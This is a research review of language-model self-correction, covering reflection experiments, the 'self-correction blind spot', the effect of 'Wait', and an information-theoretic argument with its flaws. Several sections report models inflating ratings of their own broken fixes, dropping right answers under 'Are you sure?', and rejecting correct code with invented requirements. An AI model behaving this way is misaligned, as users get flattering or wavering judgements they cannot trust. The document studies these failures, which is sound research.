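| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 (−11.5%) | 77.6% → 77.5% (0.0%) | 49.2% → 48.4% (−1.6%) |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 (−29.2%) | 82.9% → 81.5% (−1.7%) | 53.6% → 54.8% (+2.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 (−14.8%) | 80.1% → 78.7% (−1.8%) | 52.8% → 52.8% (0.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 (−8.4%) | 94.8% → 95.3% (+0.6%) | 53.6% → 52.0% (−3.0%) |

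People improved on all three tasks. The models hardly changed on maths explanations, did slightly better or worse on the order of events, and got worse at film ratings.

The human gain on film ratings is probably due partly to a poor start. The average person began with a larger error than any of the models, and even after revising was less accurate than every model's first attempt except Llama's. But a poor start can't explain the maths result, because people and Claude both began at about 83% and finished 6.5 points apart.

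The wording of the second-pass prompt also complicates the comparison. The prompt attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator", even when the model had written it, and asked the model to agree or disagree, adding that it didn't have to agree. People saw the same wording, but a model may be more likely to take it as a hint to disagree. When Tao and colleagues repeated the film task with a prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models revised far less and the losses shrank but didn't vanish, so the original wording caused some of the losses in the table.

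Tao and colleagues ran each second pass ten times with the model's first answer in view and ten times without it, to separate the effect of seeing that answer from ordinary run-to-run variation. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse with the answer in view. On the other two tasks, eight of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. Both exceptions were for Claude, which dropped from 82.9% to 80.9% on maths explanations and rose from 53.0% to 54.8% on the order of events.

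According to the paper's text, no model improved significantly, but its results table marks Claude's gain as significant (p = 0.002). The gain is four or five questions out of 250, so it has little practical importance, but it matters for the paper's theory, which predicts no such gains.

Swapping answers between people and models tested whether models failed because their first answers were too poor to build on, in which case better answers should have helped. People improved answers, or at least made them no worse, in nearly every combination, even when revising models' film ratings that were more accurate than their own. Models nearly always made one another's film ratings worse but tended to improve people's. Tao and colleagues attribute this improvement to a pull towards the models' usual answers, which helps when the original is worse than a typical model answer and hurts when it is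 better.

They found some support for this in the wording of the explanations on the maths task. After revision, all five models' explanations were closer to what the same model typically wrote without seeing an earlier answer, while people's moved slightly away. They acknowledge that other processes could produce the same drift, such as the earlier text making the model's output less varied.

Two newer models did no better on the maths explanations. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%, averaged over five runs. The result for GPT-5-mini is weak evidence about its ability to revise because, starting from 96.8%, it would have to correct wrong answers at 30 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to keep the same score. Tao and colleagues don't report film ratings for either model, so it's unclear whether the larger losses persist in newer systems.

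### Finding errors and fixing them

On maths explanations, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but on film ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often. By the test for verdicts, the decision to revise therefore carried a good deal of information about which answers were wrong in the maths task and very little in the film task.

Tao and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in accuracy on the maths task to poor repair, but the break-even condition also explains part of it. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so it has four right answers for every wrong one. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer to one of the three other options at random corrects it only a third of the time. To break even, the model would have to revise wrong answers at 12 times the rate of right ones. Revising them at 3 or even 10 times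 the rate would still lower accuracy.

To study repair alone, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct one. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the rest would repair 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% and Claude 37.2%. GPT-4o, at 33.4%, did no better than guessing, and Mistral (17.1%) and Llama (16.8%) did much worse. These last two models may have repeated the answer they had just been told was wrong, or favored another wrong option over the right one, but the repair rate doesn't show which.

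All five models still scored higher than with ordinary reflection, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from keeping right answers, since models told that an answer was right kept it at least 97% of the time.

Most of these models repaired their answers no more often than guessing would, even when told outright, "Your previous answer is incorrect." How much a bare verdict helps depends on the task. It gives away the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it leaves three options on a four-option question and an enormous number of possible changes to a faulty program. A useful reflection therefore also has to identify the step that failed or show what that step should have been.

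### The argument from information

Tao and colleagues think there is a general reason why models gain so little from reviewing their own answers. In their view, a model that receives nothing new can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer, and so its "reflection" is really a second attempt influenced by the first. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Revision can improve an answer only by reducing uncertainty about what the right answer is.
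2. In intrinsic self-correction, the model sees only the task and its own earlier answer.
3. The model produced the earlier answer from the task, using what it had learned in training, so the answer contains no additional information about what is right.
4. Revision therefore can't be expected to improve the answer.

Premise 2 is true by definition. Premise 3 is an application of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $X$ is some data, $Y$ is what one wants to know, and $t$ is any procedure applied to the data, then

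$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing data can lose information about $Y$ but can't add any. Random choices during writing don't help, since they have no connection with the right answer.

Premise 1 is the weak point because it treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. A maths problem determines its answer, so someone with unlimited time and ability would have no uncertainty after reading the question. Real solvers are uncertain because they haven't done the work yet, and mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to find the answer. If premise 1 were true in the sense the theorem requires, a model couldn't benefit from working through a problem the first time either.

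The people in the experiment are also a counterexample. The theorem applies to people as well as models. The participants received no outside information between passes, but they still improved on every task.

The paper's own measure runs into the same difficulty. Tao and colleagues define the information gained from a revision as

$$\Delta I = I(y^*;\, \hat{y}^{(2)} \mid x,\, \hat{y}^{(1)})$$

where $x$ is the task, $y^*$ the right answer, and $\hat{y}^{(1)}$ and $\hat{y}^{(2)}$ the answers before and after revision. This is conditional mutual information: how much the revised answer reveals about the right one to somebody who already has the task and the first answer. It can't be negative, because on average an extra fact never leaves an ideal reasoner worse off. The paper nevertheless reports negative gains.

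Negative gains are possible because the experiments use a different measure. Tao and colleagues estimate how often the model gives the right answer before and after revision, and take the logarithm of the ratio of the second rate to the first. If the model is right in eight runs out of ten before revision and four out of ten after, the "gain" is $\log_2(0.4/0.8) = -1$ bit. For film ratings they use the ratio of squared errors in a similar way, so Claude's 29.2% loss becomes about −0.18 bits. They acknowledge that these numbers only restate accuracy and error on a common scale and are not separate evidence.

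Measuring $\Delta I$, the quantity in the definition, wouldn't have helped. In intrinsic revision, the revised answer depends only on the task, the first answer and chance, so $\Delta I$ is always exactly zero, even when the revision corrects every mistake.

### What computation can add

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that takes the solver's limits into account. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods available to the solver. The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is the improvement in the solver's best predictions of $Y$ when it has $X$:

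$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the smallest average prediction error that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve, either without $X$ ($\varnothing$) or with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited set, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Their example is an encrypted message. In principle it contains everything the plain text does, but decrypting it creates usable information for a reader who can't break the code.

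A written calculation can do the same for a language model. Few people can see at a glance whether 2,021 is prime, even though the number itself contains all the information needed to decide. Once someone writes "43 × 47 = 2,021", a single multiplication confirms that it isn't. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out more broadly in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information, and that the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from little more than the rules. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), whose subtitle denies that self-improvement is near without a different kind of system, accepts that more computation can improve access to information already present.

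Text that adds no new information can still make a model more accurate. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the same prompt twice in a row. A model processes each word using only the words before it, so in the second copy it can process every word using the whole prompt. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97% at finding the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gains didn't come from length alone.

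Repeating a prompt isn't reflection, and the benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. But the result matters for studies like the one by Yang and colleagues, which prompted revision by asking the question again. Some of the improvement might come from rereading the question rather than reviewing the answer. Comparing reflection with a fresh attempt, as Tao and colleagues did, controls for much of this.

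Models can also improve by selecting among their own answers. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) raise the data-processing objection and reply that a model can improve without feedback by using computation to bring out knowledge it has but can't easily reach. They had seven models write 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model itself assigned the highest probability. This often beat the model's standard single answer, with no outside information. It works only when right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, so the probability has to meet the same test as a written verdict.

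The theorem still limits reflection when neither the task nor the model's training contains the needed information. A model can't work out last quarter's revenue by reflecting if the figure isn't in the prompt and the model never learned it. A film review also leaves some doubt about the rating its author gave, and further thought can't remove all of it. But the models in the experiment probably hadn't reached that limit. When Tao and colleagues combined the revised ratings of several people by majority vote, the error was 1.510, lower than any single model achieved on either pass. The reviews therefore contained more information about the ratings than the models had used.

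When the information is already available, a reflection must include work that the first attempt left out, such as recomputing a figure from the table, trying another method, or substituting the answer back into the equation. That work must also be able to give a different result when the answer is wrong.

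## Why models miss errors in their own text

Two experiments from 2023 led many researchers to think that models leave errors in their work mainly because they don't detect them, rather than because they can't fix them.

### Early evidence on detection and repair

Huang and colleagues traced several reported gains from self-correction to the use of an answer key. The key made an even bigger difference on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, than on GSM8K. Revision with the key raised GPT-3.5's CommonSenseQA score from 75.8% to 89.7%, but one round of revision without it cut the score to 38.1%, perhaps because the wrong options often looked relevant and the review prompt made the model more likely to switch to one. They concluded that models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

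Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested separately whether language models can find errors and whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically. For most kinds of puzzle, people without special training marked the first mistake, and they agreed almost perfectly. Five language models did much worse. GPT-4, the best, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2 scored 25% at most, but GPT-3.5, which hadn't written the solutions, scored only 15%, so the main difficulty doesn't seem to have been that a model was checking its own work.

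To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake once its location was known, Tyen and colleagues used a program that cut off each solution just before the mistake. The model then rewrote that step, with up to eight tries to get a different version, and finished the solution. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so Tyen and colleagues overstate the result when they call the models' ability to correct errors robust. PaLM 2 also didn't have to work out what was wrong, because the program discarded the bad step.

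*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a solution even when they were given the correct solution. Models that detect more errors don't always correct more of them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct more errors than it detects if it solves the problem again without first recognizing that its answer was wrong. When the models were given their own guesses about where the error was, their correction rates fell to 15.5% and 12.8%, respectively, so a location probably has to be right to be useful.

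Models also report errors that aren't there. On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized something correct.

### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them or because they don't use it. The test puts the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, the experimenter writes "The answer is 3." into the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have the knowledge to correct it.

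Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{same error in the user's message})}$$

The rate is 0 if the location makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from the error in its own reply. (If the model never recovers from the error in the user's message either, Tsui sets the rate to 0.)

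The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder maths problems with mistakes that a language model had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, but it varied widely between them. When the error was in the model's own reply, Llama-4-Scout reached the right answer on 97.6% of the trivial questions and Qwen3-14B on 0.4%.

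Tsui also tested two Claude models, whose blind spots averaged 52.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4% (Claude Sonnet 4).

| | Right answers, error in user's message | Right answers, same error in model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trivial questions | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, GSM8K | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, harder maths | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |
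| Claude Sonnet 4, trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GSM8K | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, harder maths | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

Oddly, Sonnet 4 did worst on the trivial questions when the error was in its own reply. One possible reason is that "The answer is 3." already looks like a finished reply, and in Tsui's example the model ends its turn there. When the same sentence is in the user's message, the model has to write something, and almost anything it writes about 1 + 1 will include the right answer. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to stop writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

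The measure also counts right final answers, so a model that ignored the user's faulty solution and solved the problem afresh would get full credit without detecting the error.

### What "Wait" does

Tsui then added one word after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue. The table shows average accuracy for the 14 open models.

| | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
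| Error in model's reply, nothing added | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "However" added | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" added | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" added | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

The word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. Tsui concludes that the models already had the ability to correct themselves and that the word activated it.

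The word might instead work as a hint that the answer is wrong. That hint would be enough for almost half of the trivial questions, because they ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and rejecting one leaves the other. It can't by itself explain the GSM8K result, because knowing that a multi-step solution is wrong doesn't reveal the right answer. The models must have been able to redo the work.

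Tsui added "Wait" only after wrong answers, so the test doesn't show whether the models could also tell that the work needed redoing. A model could do just as well by discarding whatever came before "Wait" and starting again, without detecting any error. Measuring detection would also require adding "Wait" after right answers and counting how many the model changed to wrong ones. A neutral word would be a useful control too, since "But" and "However" also suggest that something is wrong.

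Related experiments suggest that the word "wait" prompts a check but also makes objections more likely in general. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) made models begin their replies to users with "Wait a minute". The models challenged more of the users' false statements, and in English some did as well as when directly asked to verify them. But some of the gains came with more objections to true statements. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave models partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error and recorded whether they soon wrote "wait", "hmm" or a similar word. After one kind of reinforcement learning, OLMo-3, an open model, became better at distinguishing the two cases but also more likely to write such words in general.

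A model can also write "Wait" without changing its answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found the word in both correct and incorrect chains of reasoning, often where the model had already reached its answer and was double-checking it. Tsui's result shows at most that models can often redo work they would otherwise have left alone, not that they can identify which work to redo.

### Training data and conversational role

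Tsui's explanation for the blind spot is that ordinary training examples rarely show a model making a mistake and then correcting it. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but", "however" and "hmm" in datasets used to train models to follow instructions. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. (Reasoning text is also much longer, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference.)

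Kou and colleagues also found that models mostly get the word "wait" from training text. Base models that hardly used the word picked it up in 13 of 14 cases when fine-tuned on reasoning text, but in only one of 18 runs with reinforcement learning alone.

To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning text, over 98% of them not about maths. The blind spot fell by an average of 76% across the three sets of errors. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. That fall accounts for a small part of the measured reduction in the blind spot. Such training evidently helps, but this doesn't prove that the lack of such examples caused the blind spot, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

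Tsui also recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the last token of the error in both versions of the test, and took the average difference between the versions. Subtracting this difference while the model processed an error in its own reply shifted its activations towards those it has when the user makes the error. On GSM8K, this raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The model's representation of who is speaking therefore affects whether it corrects the error. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

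### Asking for an audit

Developers who use reflection prompts ask a model to check its work. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location of an error still matters when a model is asked to check. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and kept 30 tasks per setting on which the model failed to point it out. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some versions, they first repeated the claim word for word as a user message, as the output of a calculator tool, or in a system message labelled "memory".

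In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim in at least one of these places made models significantly more likely to name and reject it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Putting "Wait" before the claim in the user message usually added nothing. The table shows the results for two models on arithmetic problems and the share of final answers that were right.

| Where the claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B: named the error | Qwen2.5-72B: right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B: named the error | Llama-3.3-70B: right final answer |
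|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also in a tool output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also in a "memory" message | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

When the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Llama never mentioned the error but still gave the right final answer 70% of the time, apparently because it recalculated the value. Repeating the claim elsewhere made both models far more likely to mention the error, but none of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. Whether a written reflection mentions an error therefore doesn't establish whether the final answer is right.

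Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tested a version with the second copy in the model's own reasoning. Qwen then named the error 23.3% of the time, barely more than with one copy. With plain square brackets around the copy, the rate was 33.3%. With a system message that had a meaningless label, it was only 30.0%, so the system role alone can't explain the 70% reached with the label "memory". The word "memory" seems to have made the claim look like something to check. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are able to check a claim in their own reasoning but lack a practised way to pick it out and reject it.

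### Grading work in a fresh conversation

A model can also review its work without knowing where an error might be. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix real software bugs and rate each fix from 0 to 10 for correctness. The model rated the fix either in the conversation where it had written it or in a new conversation where the fix appeared in a user message. The researchers then ran the software's tests to see which fixes worked.

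They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated it in its next turn, and 0.89 when it rated it in the same reply. The ratings were still informative, but they rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, so the two became harder to tell apart. Telling a model that it had written the fix had little effect, and more hidden reasoning before the rating didn't reliably help.

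This suggests the easy remedy of pasting the work into a new session. Song (2026) tried it with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*. The model wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them three times under each of four conditions. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that the model found, and F1 combines the two.

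| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session: full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review: conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session: original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session: the work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

A review in a new session that saw only the work did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported that the second difference was significant too. Song later excluded one of the same-session runs after finding that 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, and couldn't confirm that those findings were the model's own output.

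The remaining comparison is also flawed, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, while the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. Song suggests that a fresh session removes the trigger for Tsui's blind spot but notes that the experiment didn't measure this. Even the reviews with the best recall missed more than 70% of the planted errors by this scoring.

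### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way an error spreads through a model's later computations. Let $h_t$ be the model's internal state at token $t$. If a small change in one state changes the next by a factor $J_t$ (a matrix), the effect after $T$ tokens is the product

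$$F_T=J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If $\rho<1$, repeated application of $F_T$ shrinks any disturbance towards zero. If $\rho>1$, some disturbances grow. Petrova and Vejsiu assume that the $J_t$ are bounded, that each state equals the previous one plus a smooth update, and that $F_T$ has a single largest eigenvalue. They then state two theorems: the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho\ge 1$, and a word such as "Wait" restores correction exactly when its relative effect on the internal state, $\kappa$, satisfies

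$$\kappa>\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The proof of the first theorem establishes only the standard fact about growing and shrinking disturbances. The paper then asserts, without proof, that the model can't detect an error if the disturbance doesn't shrink. It also asserts that the model doesn't have this problem with errors in the user's message, even though the same network processes those errors and they also influence every later token.

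The second theorem fails even under its own assumptions. When $\rho\ge 1$, its threshold for $\kappa$, $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should restore correction. The threshold is a meaningful requirement only when $\rho<1$, where there is no blind spot according to the first theorem. The proof also derives the opposite inequality and then reverses it with a brief verbal argument.

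The experiments don't resolve the theory's problems. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate $\rho$ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models, with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. This fits the first theorem, but two models of each kind are too few to rule out other differences between ordinary and reasoning models as the cause. The four rates average 35.7%, yet in the main results they report a starting average of 64.5% for the same four models. That is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models, and the 6.9% they report with "Wait" is exactly what remains after an 89.3% reduction. To explain the effect of "Wait", they use $\rho=0.95$, at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

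### Weighing the explanations

Models may miss errors in their own text partly because they prefer their own style. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier findings that GPT-4 can recognize its own writing, and that models give higher scores to text they find more predictable, which includes their own. They also found the strongest bias when the model had actually written the work it was rating. But style can't explain the blind spot in Tsui's test, because the wording is identical in both versions and the tested models didn't choose it.

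A better explanation for why models miss planted errors is that they treat their earlier text as something to continue. Chen and colleagues planted false claims in tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved correctly. Under a neutral prompt, the model adopted the false claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. Lack of knowledge can't account for that difference. Training on polished answers would encourage this tendency, and a prompt that presupposes an error may interrupt it.

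However, the model didn't make the planted errors itself, so it may well know better. The gap in knowledge or reasoning behind a model's own mistake is likely to remain when the model checks its work. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, moved them into a user's message, and asked the same models again. They reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, and some of these may be lucky second attempts rather than recognized errors.

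Tsui treats those figures as a minimum for how many of their own errors the models knew enough to catch. Changing the speaker alone had little effect, since about nine in ten of the errors remained. Tao and colleagues' models also had trouble telling good film ratings from bad ones, even though the prompt attributed the ratings to another annotator.

The software ratings are an exception. In a new conversation, models could tell almost perfectly which of their own fixes worked, so they had the knowledge to judge them. These models were larger and newer than Tsui's three, and they only had to grade a fix, not write a better one. For the small models' own maths and factual errors, the bigger obstacle looks like missing knowledge or ability, which a new conversation doesn't supply.

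## How the prompt and training shape the verdict

In a new conversation, the models that Khullar and colleagues tested could identify almost perfectly which of their own software fixes worked. Such a model may still write an empty reflection if the prompt makes the same reply natural however the work turned out.

Huang attributes the boilerplate in the ReFlect pilot to several features of its setup. The checklist appeared every three steps, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The model had to argue for its solution and check it in the same stream of text, and its verdict changed nothing in the system. Each question also has an obvious default answer. For example, "no contradictions" fits most steps of most tasks. The pilot tested all these features together, so it can't show which of them matter, but other experiments provide some evidence about each.

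### Defaults, schedules and consequences

A prompt can lead a model toward a verdict. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), two models looking for signs of poor design in code reported almost no defects when the prompt stated that the code had already passed an automated analysis. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that models reported fewer security holes when the prompt mentioned the benefit of letting code through, while a warning about the consequences of missing a hole had little effect. Both prompts are much more leading than a checklist, so it remains a conjecture that neutral stock questions are enough to produce stock answers.

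If an agent makes a mistake in one step out of 30 and has a scheduled review every three steps, about 90% of reviews will cover no new mistake. "On track" will then usually be right, unless old mistakes are still in the work. Models often respond to such frequencies when the prompt states them. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were written by AI and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. This made the models more inclined to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share. But a checklist doesn't state how common errors are, so a model would have to learn how common they are from its training or from earlier reviews in the log.

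*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) directly tested the timing of reflection. The team ran a GPT-4.1 agent on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark. The agent reflected either at every step or only after steps that a second model had scored below a threshold. The task counts below are calculated from the team's percentages.

| When the agent reflected | Tasks solved (of 165) |
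|---|---|
| Never | 92 |
| At every step | 91 |
| After steps scored below 8 | 88 |
| After steps scored below 5 | 86 |
| After steps scored below 2 | 93 |

The best reflection schedule solved one more task than no reflection at all, and the results don't improve steadily as reflection becomes rarer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so they are weak support for the team's conclusion that the benefit of reflection depends mainly on knowing when to reflect.

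Some systems attach a consequence to the verdict. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe an agent whose reviewer can order a return to an earlier checkpoint, undoing the agent's actions since then. If the reviewer lets the agent continue, it also sets the number of steps until the next scheduled review:

$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$$

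Here $\rho$ is the urgency the reviewer assigns, from 0 to 1, so doubtful work gets reviewed sooner. The system raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the comparison methods. It also changed what the agent remembers after a failure and where it resumes, so the gain can't be credited to review timing alone.

There is better evidence on models checking their reasoning in the same text where they produced it. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) looked at errors that four models had made on questions about images. The models corrected 21% to 42% of the errors with their faulty reasoning still in view, and 46% to 61% without it. Replacing the words that introduced the reflection with a neutral continuation made a difference of at most 0.8 points. The earlier reasoning hindered these models much more than the wording of the request to reflect.

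Huang also built a system with the structure that the checklist lacked: an explicit record of goals, assumptions and evidence, separate operations for inspecting and repairing the work, and a controller that decided when to run those operations. It averaged 15.0% over the two models, the same as direct answers under the same scoring. On 84% of problems, the step meant to fill the record extracted no evidence, and the operations ran on at most 5% of steps. Huang concludes that models of this size can't supply the record the design needs. The structure may still matter for stronger models.

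### When the prompt invites doubt

If models simply approved whatever they had written, a prompt that invites criticism should help. Often it makes them abandon right answers instead.

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All seven became less accurate. GPT-4o fell from 84.1% to 79.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69.6% to 49.2%, roughly chance. Over ten rounds of the same challenge, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

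The researchers called this "answer wavering" and looked for it inside the Llama models by checking which answer each layer favored. The favored answer switched more often when the model reconsidered than when it first answered (14.1% against 8.3%). In Llama-3-8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." had very similar effects across layers, so the model processed a polite question much like a denial.

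The researchers measured what they called prompt bias by removing parts of the input and recording how much less likely the model's answer became. The follow-up prompt tended to have the most influence on the new answer when the model dropped a right answer, while the original question tended to matter more when the model kept one. In support of this reading, repeating the question after "Think and answer again" cut the share of right answers that GPT-4o lost from 11.3% to 6.0%. The proportional drop was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, from 58.8% to 52.8%.

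The wording of the request also matters, but neutral wording doesn't always prevent self-correction from lowering accuracy. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that asking a model to "find problems" pushes it to change its answer, and reported gains for every tested model when the wording was neutral and the output had no randomness. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also turned off randomness and used a prompt they considered fair, but accuracy fell.

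More recent models still change right answers to wrong ones when challenged, although how often they do so varies widely. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models released in 2025 the same 200 maths and reasoning questions. They challenged every answer, right or wrong, in two separate ways.

| | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
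|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (7 repaired, 2 lost) | 166 (11 repaired, 14 lost) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (6 repaired, 72 lost) | 114 (11 repaired, 30 lost) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (10 repaired, 9 lost) | 49 (11 repaired, 93 lost) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (12 repaired, 6 lost) | 77 (18 repaired, 14 lost) |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its right answers after a three-word question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 71% of its own after a flat contradiction. The two models started with almost the same accuracy, so a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how it will react to doubt. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports the same for seven frontier models that faced counterarguments.

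A prompt may invite doubt without the developer meaning it to. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs, each in a correct and a faulty version, and asked whether the code met its requirement. In one prompt they asked only for yes or no. In a longer one they asked for yes or no first, then for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

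On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 of 164 correct programs with the short prompt and 120 with the long one, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from four to none. When the models rejected correct code, their most common complaint was a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14% of cases, they invented a requirement.

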